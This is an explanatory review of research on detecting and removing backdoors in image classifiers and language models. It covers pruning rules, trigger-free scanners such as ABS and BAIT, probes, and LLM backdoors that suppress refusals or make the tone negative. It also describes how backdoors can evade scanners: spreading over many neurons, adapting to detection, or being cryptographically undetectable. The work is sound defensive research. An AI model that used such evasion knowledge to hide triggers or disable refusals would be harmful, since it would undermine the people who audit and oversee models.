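In this formula wₖ holds the channel's own weights, and σ(W) is the largest factor by which an earlier layer's weights can lengthen any list of numbers. All the channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so ranking them requires only their own weights. The team arranges each channel's weights as a matrix Wₖ and prunes the channel if

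σ(Wₖ) > layer mean + u × layer standard deviation

with u = 3 on CIFAR-10. In a layer where 63 channels score 1 and one scores 5, the mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation 0.50, so the threshold is about 2.55 and only the last channel goes.

The method needs no images and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%.

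A high bound means that some input might excite the channel strongly, but it doesn't show whether that input is a backdoor trigger, such as a sticker, or a natural feature, such as antlers. The rule will also usually prune something. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one channel in 740 would exceed the threshold by chance. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in the ResNet-18 that both teams used, so a clean model would lose about six.

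### The yardstick that a defender lacks

Researchers who planted a trigger themselves can check which neurons react to it. Zheng and colleagues call the reaction *trigger-activated change*, or TAC. It is the average difference between a channel's output on a picture and on the same picture with the trigger:

TAC(k) = (1/N) × sum over x of ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x with trigger)‖

Most of the channels with extremely high TAC also had unusually high Lipschitz bounds, which is the team's main evidence for its pruning rule. A defender usually cannot compute TAC because it requires the trigger.

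TAC is limited even as a yardstick because it only compares recorded activations. Such a comparison can show that a neuron reacts to the trigger, but showing that the label depends on that neuron requires ablation.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate TAC in the last hidden layer from clean pictures alone. They assume that a trigger changes the activations there only slightly, but enough to send every picture to the target label. For each class k, they look for the shortest list of changes s that would do this:

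minimise ½‖s‖² so that (wₖ − wⱼ) · (a(x) + s) ≥ 0 for every picture x and every other class j

where a(x) is the list of activations on picture x, and wₖ holds the weights leading to the logit of class k. Suppose there are two neurons and one other class, wₖ − wⱼ is (3, 4), and class k trails by 10 on the worst picture. The shortest s is (1.2, 1.6), since 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, and its length is 2.

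Poisoning tends to move the boundary of the target class closer to the clean pictures, so the target should need an unusually short s. Each length is measured in standard deviations from the average over all classes. On CIFAR-10, the target class came out between −2.35 and −2.92 for six attacks, while the lowest class in a clean model was at −1.48. The threshold was −2 on CIFAR-10 but had to be −3.5 on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, where a clean model reached −2.45. The comparison includes only one clean model per dataset, too few to estimate the false positive rate well. A class with a very strong natural feature might also need a short s.

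After finding the target class, Iwahana and colleagues fine-tune the model so that it still classifies pictures correctly when s is added to their activations. They compared this with the older methods on six attacks, giving every method that needs data 5% of the training set. Each table cell shows the average attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
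|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100%, 94% | 99%, 94% | 100%, 62% |
| Fine-Pruning | 20%, 93% | 65%, 95% | 33%, 58% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 49%, 90% | 59%, 84% | 81%, 37% |
| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | 29%, 76% | 52%, 81% | 2%, 53% |
| Fine-tuning with the estimated TAC | 2%, 92% | 2%, 94% | 0.4%, 59% |

The older methods did far worse here than in their own papers. On CIFAR-10, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average attack success rate of 1% in Wu and Wang's tests, 18% in those of Zheng and colleagues, and 49% in the tests here. The attacks and settings differed, but researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. The figures they report for their own methods, including the one in the last row, are therefore probably close to the best those methods can do.

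FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model without trying to identify backdoor neurons, did slightly better than the new method on CIFAR-10, with an attack success rate of 2.0% and an accuracy of 92.9%. A defender can therefore remove a backdoor without learning which neurons carried it.

Iwahana and colleagues tried pruning the neurons that their estimate identified. On CIFAR-10, this left an average attack success rate of 46%. In a traffic-sign model with a patch trigger, pruning cut the rate from 100% to 0.3% and barely changed accuracy. But when the team fine-tuned the pruned model on clean pictures, the rate went back up to 98.8%. Those pictures contained no triggers, so the model could not have relearned the backdoor from them. Enough of the backdoor must have survived the pruning for ordinary training to restore it.

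### From pruning to detection

The same signs can help to decide whether a model has a backdoor in the first place. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, use Wu and Wang's perturbation for this. Its effect varied a lot with the random starting point, so they added a mask over the features in the last hidden layer, chosen to minimise

error using only the features inside the mask − error using only those outside it + λ × size of the mask

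The mask should contain a small set of features that is enough to classify clean pictures, and any backdoor features should lie outside it. BAN runs clean pictures through the perturbed model using only the features outside the mask, and reports a backdoor if a large share of the pictures get the same wrong label. Restricting the features this way hardly affected accuracy under perturbation in the clean models, but reduced it much more in the backdoored ones.

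Without the last term in the formula, the mask can grow to cover every feature, which leaves nothing outside it to test. Xu and colleagues found this flaw in BTI-DBF, the best earlier method of this kind. BAN's detection rate was 9.99% higher on average, and it ran 1.4 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and five times as fast on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

BAN assumes that perturbing ordinary neurons spreads errors over all the classes, while perturbing backdoor neurons concentrates them in one class. A model that relies heavily on antlers to recognize deer might be an exception, since perturbing its antler neuron could make it misclassify many pictures as "deer".

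Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, worked on a different kind of classifier, an intrusion detector that labels records of network traffic as benign or malicious. For any single input, each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off, and the output score before its final function is just a weighted sum of the input features. The contribution of feature j is

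φⱼ = βⱼ × xⱼ

where xⱼ is the feature's value and βⱼ is how much the score changes per unit of it. An *active path* is a chain of weights that runs from an input feature to the output through neurons that are on.

The team's trigger was a time-to-live value, a counter that limits how far a data packet can travel. The highest value in a record was normally between 62 and 64. The team set it to 66 in 1% of the records and labelled all of those benign, including the malicious ones. They then took the records that the model classified as benign and grouped them by feature contributions. One group held 3,233 records, all with the value 66. The team deleted weights leading out of this time-to-live feature on paths that the group used more than 50 times. Accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose from 5% to 91%, while accuracy on malicious traffic without it fell only from 91.3% to 90.9%.

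Unlike the pruning methods, this method needs data that contains the trigger, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. Høyheim and colleagues also say that it cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or a correlation between features. If the value 66 had come from one oddly configured machine that sent only harmless traffic, the records could have formed the same kind of group, and the same repair could have worked. The team leaves that judgement to an analyst who knows what normal traffic looks like.

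### Removing a spurious correlation

If a defender prunes ten neurons and the trigger stops working while the model is otherwise unharmed, the trigger's effect depended on those neurons in that network. This does not prove that anybody planted the trigger. Pruning a clean model's antler neurons might also stop an antler-like patch from producing "deer".

An experiment in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing this. The team took 1,000 training pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half of them. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures learned to rely partly on the writing. It classified 69.9% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 58.8% when each picture carried a randomly chosen class name.

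To find the neurons responsible, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN, a system that writes a short description of the image regions that activate a neuron most. For 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined, the description contained "text", "word" or "letter". They switched off each of these alone and measured the loss of accuracy on held-out pictures without misleading text. Then they switched them off cumulatively, starting with those that had reduced accuracy least. With 13 off, accuracy on pictures with misleading text had risen by 4.9 points. When they applied the same procedure to all the neurons, regardless of description, the gain was less than one point.

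The team chose the number 13 by looking at the misleading pictures. When it didn't use them, the gain was 3.1 points, which is a fairer estimate of what someone could gain without knowing about the problem in advance.

| | Adversarial Neuron Pruning, blended trigger | Ablation of text neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | trigger added, label changed to the target | class name added, label left correct |
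| How the team chose neurons | sensitivity to perturbation | descriptions that mention text |
| Neurons switched off | 233 | 13 |
| Effect | attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.5% | accuracy with misleading text rose from 58.8% to 63.7% |

The experiments in both columns choose neurons by some sign, switch them off, and check whether the unwanted feature loses its influence. Pruning removed the backdoor's influence far more completely than ablation removed the text's, but this is weak evidence that planted links are easier to remove, because the experiments used different measures and the text experiment involved ten class names instead of one trigger. The order in which the text experiment switched off neurons may also have spared the most influential text neurons, because the held-out pictures came from the training set, where any writing was correct and therefore helpful.

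The first row of the table matters most for the question of origin. An attacker might also carry out a clean-label attack by writing "truck" on pictures of trucks and leaving the labels alone. As with the cats in hats, an attacker who made the same changes would have produced the same model, so the ablation would have had the same effect. The researchers knew where the link came from because they had made it themselves.

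### Controls

Even the narrower claim that certain neurons carried a backdoor requires comparing them with other neurons. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues removed neurons from an ImageNet classifier in steps of 2%, ordered by features of their descriptions, and compared the damage with that from removing neurons in five random orders. Removing neurons described with many adjectives did more damage than removing random ones, while removing neurons whose descriptions combined very dissimilar words did less. A backdoor test should likewise prune the same number of random neurons from the same layers, especially when pruning removes most of a layer, as in *Fine-Pruning*. Sorting all neurons by the same rule, as in the text experiment, is a stricter control because it shows whether the effect depended on the suspect neurons or came from the sorting alone.

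The attack success rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy on clean pictures. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the success rate of a warping attack on a ResNet-50 from 99% to 0%, but the model then classified only 12% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. After Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, a ResNet-18 with the same kind of attack had a success rate of 100% and an accuracy of 10%, presumably because the ruined model gave nearly every picture the target label. Accuracy for each class is also worth checking, since the overall figure can hide a large loss in one class.

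A third control is to apply the same treatment to a clean model. Wu and Wang did this with the perturbation and found that clean models are sensitive too. For pruning, the most useful clean model would have a strong natural trigger or a known spurious correlation, so that there is something to remove. For example, one could train two models on pictures containing the same yellow sticker, which would appear on many kinds of picture, all relabelled "truck", in the first model's training data and only on real trucks in the second's. If the same pruning method removed the sticker's effect equally well in both, its success on a model of unknown history would not show whether someone had planted the trigger.

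## When does testing one neuron at a time fail?

ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to expose a backdoor. If the backdoor works through a group of neurons that each have little effect alone, ABS is unlikely to include any of them in its list of ten suspect neurons.

### The evidence for a single sufficient neuron

The assumption held in every backdoored model that Liu and colleagues studied, because any one of a model's confirmed neurons was enough to reconstruct a working trigger. Models had two to eight confirmed neurons on average. The team counted a neuron as confirmed if its REASR was within 5 percentage points of the best score among the model's ten suspects, so no model could have more than ten.

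Using all the confirmed neurons together gave no better triggers, so these backdoors evidently didn't need a group of neurons. But the experiment can't show whether other backdoors need one, because it included only neurons that had already passed the test individually.

Liu and colleagues expect that a more sophisticated attack could make a backdoor depend on several neurons. When they tested ABS against attackers who knew about the scan, it still detected every backdoored model but had to check 40 suspect neurons instead of 10. Ordinary attacks may also be a problem, because ABS missed the lightly poisoned models of Qiu and colleagues, who suspect that light poisoning spreads a backdoor over many neurons.

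### Groups that stimulation can and cannot find

Whether stimulation misses a group of neurons depends on how the later layers combine them. Suppose a trigger raises each of 50 neurons from 0 to 1, and the target label wins when their sum reaches 40. Raising one neuron to 40 also makes the target label win, so stimulation can flag that neuron even though it carries only a fiftieth of the trigger's signal. ABS would then try to design a picture that raises this neuron to 40 while changing the rest of the layer as little as possible. The real trigger raises it only to 1, so the reconstruction would probably fail, and ABS would reject the neuron.

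Other combinations don't show up in the sweep at all. Suppose the target logit is the smaller of two activations, a and b. For activations of zero or more, a ReLU network can compute this as

min(a, b) = a − relu(a − b)

If b is 0 on a clean picture, the result is a − a = 0 for every value of a, so the curve stays flat however far the sweep goes. The AND network described earlier, relu(a + b − 1), is easier to find if the sweep goes beyond 1, because its output then rises even when b is 0.

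Testing pairs of neurons would expose the backdoor in this example, but the number of tests grows very quickly. The table assumes a layer of 1,000 neurons and 20 test values for each neuron in the group.

| Neurons per group | Number of groups | Runs per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 | about 200 million |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | about 1.3 trillion |

Liu and colleagues say that stimulating groups of neurons would require little change to their software. The hard part is guessing which neurons interact, so that the scanner doesn't have to try every combination. EX-RAY avoids this guesswork by adjusting a mask over the whole layer at once, but only after another scanner has found a trigger.

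Even a much better search would miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor some classifiers so that no efficient test can tell them from clean ones, even with full access to the weights.

Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labelled data can't keep the model's rule for recognising triggers secret from a defender who has enough labelled examples. If training can teach the model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many can run the same training and learn it too. This result assumes the defender has known examples of triggers, so it doesn't show that a scanner without any can detect the backdoor.

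### Neurons that respond to several features

A single neuron in a large language model often responds to several unrelated features, as Reese and colleagues note. In an image classifier, a neuron might respond both to an attacker's sticker and to wings. Increasing its activation would then raise the outputs for two labels, so ABS would give it a low score and probably miss it.

The network itself can still tell the features apart by combining neurons. Here is an invented layer in which two neurons represent three features.

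| Feature in the picture | Neuron a | Neuron b | (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wings | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sticker | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No threshold on neuron a separates the sticker from both other features, because a is higher for wheels and lower for wings. Neuron b has the same problem. But the average of the two neurons is above 1.5 only for the sticker. Researchers call a weighted combination like this a *direction*, and a linear probe is a classifier based on one.

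### TrojAI's search for a trigger feature

Reese and colleagues tried to find a trigger's direction with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations down into features, as in *SALVE*. They compared two language models that answer questions about a passage, one clean and one with a backdoor that made it give "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the passage. The autoencoders had 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Many of the features the team looked at had recognisable themes, such as quantities or music.

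The team then recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh". Some passages contained "playfully", some contained the harmless control word "talkative", and some contained neither. To compare two sets of active features, they used

overlap = number of features in both sets / number of features in either set

If 30 features are in both sets and 50 are in at least one, the overlap is 0.6. A feature tied to the trigger should have made the overlap between passages with and without "playfully" lower in the backdoored model than in the clean one. This overlap was lower in several layers, but the overlap between harmless passages was also lower, so the trigger did not cause the difference.

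The autoencoders therefore revealed no feature tied to the trigger. This evidence is limited because it comes from one backdoored model. The test also looked at words other than "playfully", so it would have missed a feature that was active only on that word. Reese and colleagues think that autoencoders might learn such a feature if their training focused on the backdoor.

Linear probes did much better. The team took 40 large language models, some with several trojans, and trained a probe for each trojan at each layer. Each probe's direction was the average activation at the end of texts that set off the trojan minus the average for texts that did not. In the invented layer above, the sticker's activations are (2, 2) and the other two rows average (1.5, 1.5). The difference, (0.5, 0.5), gives exactly the combination in the last column.

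Using the best layer's probe for each trojan, the team reported a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Scores generally levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. The mean best score was 0.998 when the testers had planted the trojan using training texts that always put the attacker's text directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the attacker's text could appear anywhere later.

A trojan's activity is therefore usually easy to detect from many neurons together. The experiment didn't test single neurons, so some of them might have done well too. The probes also only read activations, so they can't show whether the model uses the direction they find to produce the attacker's text. For a scanner, the bigger obstacle is that training such a probe requires texts containing the trigger.

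### How concentrated are backdoors in language models?

If a backdoor occupies few neurons, removing parts of the network might disable it before the model loses much general ability. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on language models they had backdoored. When triggered, one kind of backdoor stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and another gave its answers a strongly negative tone. The team measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25% and the intact models scored a little under 60%.

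| Half of these removed | Backdoor | Attack success rate | MMLU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | stops refusals | 21% → 10% | 43–45% |
| Layers of neurons | stops refusals | 21% → 7% | 43–45% |
| Either of these | negative tone | 46% → 26% | 44% |

Pruning weakened both backdoors but removed neither. The models also lost roughly two fifths of their MMLU performance above the 25% expected from guessing, in every row of the results. The negative-tone backdoor's success rate fell by about two fifths too, while the refusal backdoor's fell by between half and two thirds. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor is more concentrated than general ability, while the negative-tone backdoor is at least as spread out, but these losses suggest a less sharp contrast.

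When the team removed 90% of the network, the negative-tone backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, but the model's MMLU score fell to chance. A model this damaged might write negative-sounding text with or without the trigger, so the rise is weak evidence that the backdoor survived.

These experiments removed parts by type, by weight size or at random, without first looking for neurons that react to the trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, do look for such neurons. Their method, DeCNIP, first searches for strings of text that make the model answer harmful requests. It then compares each neuron's average activation with such a string, t, and without one, n. If both are positive, it selects the neuron when

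t − n > η and (t − n)/n > λ

For one model, η was 1 and λ was 0.25. A neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 passes both tests, since the rise is 1.5 and the ratio is 0.75. A neuron that rises from 10 to 11.5 fails the second test, because the ratio is 0.15. In parts of the network where activations can be negative, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose average changes sign and moves by more than η. It then shrinks the weights of the selected neurons, which make up about 0.1% of the total.

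Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP reduced the average attack success rate from 65.18% to 2.90%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The best other defence left the rate at 22.61%. On a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, DeCNIP reduced the rate from 56.53% to 7.33%.

The two sets of results are compatible. All four attacks that Li and colleagues used make a model comply with harmful requests, and Hughes and colleagues found this kind of backdoor to be more concentrated. DeCNIP also chooses neurons by their reaction to a trigger-like string, which should be far more precise than removing half of the network. Li and colleagues adjusted η and λ for each model to keep the share of weakened neurons within a reasonable range, so the 0.1% figure partly reflects their settings. In a model with 350,000 neurons, 0.1% would still mean weakening 350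 neurons together. Removing a backdoor this way doesn't show that testing the neurons one at a time would have found it.

It is also unclear how many of these neurons belong to the planted backdoor. The strings DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish and bore little relation to the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues tried similar searches and never recovered a planted trigger. They found generic strings that get a model to ignore its safety training, and such strings also work on clean models. DeCNIP may therefore weaken neurons behind an ordinary vulnerability along with those behind the backdoor. The original triggers also had a low attack success rate, 2.52%, perhaps because they depend on some of the same neurons as the strings DeCNIP found. Running the method on clean models would show how many "critical" neurons it finds when there is no backdoor.

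Hughes and colleagues had some success in telling planted triggers from generic strings by using a measure that covers many weights at once. They took the strength of a behaviour inside the model, such as refusal, and measured how strongly small changes to the input altered the influence of the last layers' weights on it. Call this sensitivity σ. For each candidate string, they computed

ratio = σ with the string / σ without it

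Most planted triggers had a ratio below 0.8, while most other strings that produced the unwanted behaviour had a ratio above 0.8. The team knew which strings they had planted, so it is unclear whether a cut-off chosen in advance would work as well on unfamiliar models.

### Neurons that work but are not unique

A recent dispute about hallucination, in which language models make up facts, shows how easily researchers can mistake one useful set of neurons for the only one. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is made up. The team measured how much each neuron contributed to true and false answers to trivia questions, then trained a classifier on these measurements. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights drove most of the weights to zero, and the team kept the neurons with positive weights.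 In a model with 27 billion parameters, the classifier was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for one that used the same number of random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations together by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. They were more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading information, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, or obey a harmful instruction.

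Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two smaller models. In one, they selected 9 of 348,160 neurons. Suppressing these lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The effect was statistically significant but small. Its direction is also puzzling, because suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should make answers more accurate.

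They then tested whether the selected neurons were special. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method left out. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the resulting sets overlapped by an average of only 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the questions.

This can happen because of the penalty. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them.

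| Weights on the two neurons | Prediction | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | same | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | same | 1 | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | same | 1 | ½ |

A penalty on absolute weights does not favour any row, so small chance variations in the data can decide which neuron the classifier keeps. A penalty on squared weights favours sharing weight among neurons. When Cavus and colleagues switched to squared weights and selected the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the neurons from the original selection appeared again.

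Suppressing a selected neuron can still change the model's behaviour because it removes that neuron's own contribution, but the similar neurons that the method left out continue to contribute. These neurons differ from the backup neurons described earlier, which become active only after the main neuron is disabled.

This kind of redundancy is mostly harmless for a scanner such as ABS. If five neurons all lead to the trigger, the scan can find it from any of them. But the neuron it picks isn't the only backdoor neuron, and a defender who switched off only that one might leave the backdoor working through the other four.

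### A scanner that stimulates no neurons

BAIT, a scanner from the same Purdue group as ABS, won TrojAI's language model rounds. It searches for the text that the backdoor makes the model produce, without stimulating neurons or looking for the trigger.

BAIT relies on language models writing one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. A model that has learned to output a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned to predict each word of that sentence from the previous ones. If someone supplies the first word after an ordinary prompt, the model will often complete the sentence without the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how BAIT uses this by trying every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word. The continuation varies with the prompt after most tokens but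 stays the same after the first token of the attacker's text.

One of the planted texts in the Purdue group's experiments was "Michael! He is the best!" BAIT reports a backdoor if the model continues "Michael" with the rest of that text after many different questions, such as one about cooking and one about history. Because BAIT uses a limited number of prompts, the correct next token may not always be ranked as the most likely. It therefore follows several likely tokens at each step and drops sequences for which the model's predictions are too uncertain.

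This search is much smaller than a search for triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 possible first tokens, but about a billion possible two-token triggers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's average AUC on 153 language models was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for rival methods. In TrojAI, BAIT scored 1.00. Another team also reached 1.00 in the April 2024 round, so that round was probably too easy to separate the best methods.

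BAIT also assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed text. A backdoor that makes answers negative or stops refusals can produce different words every time, so BAIT should have little to find. A clean model might also have learned a stock phrase, such as a standard disclaimer, so well that it completes the phrase after any prompt. BAIT would then have trouble telling the phrase from a backdoor's output, just as ABS has trouble telling antlers from a trigger.
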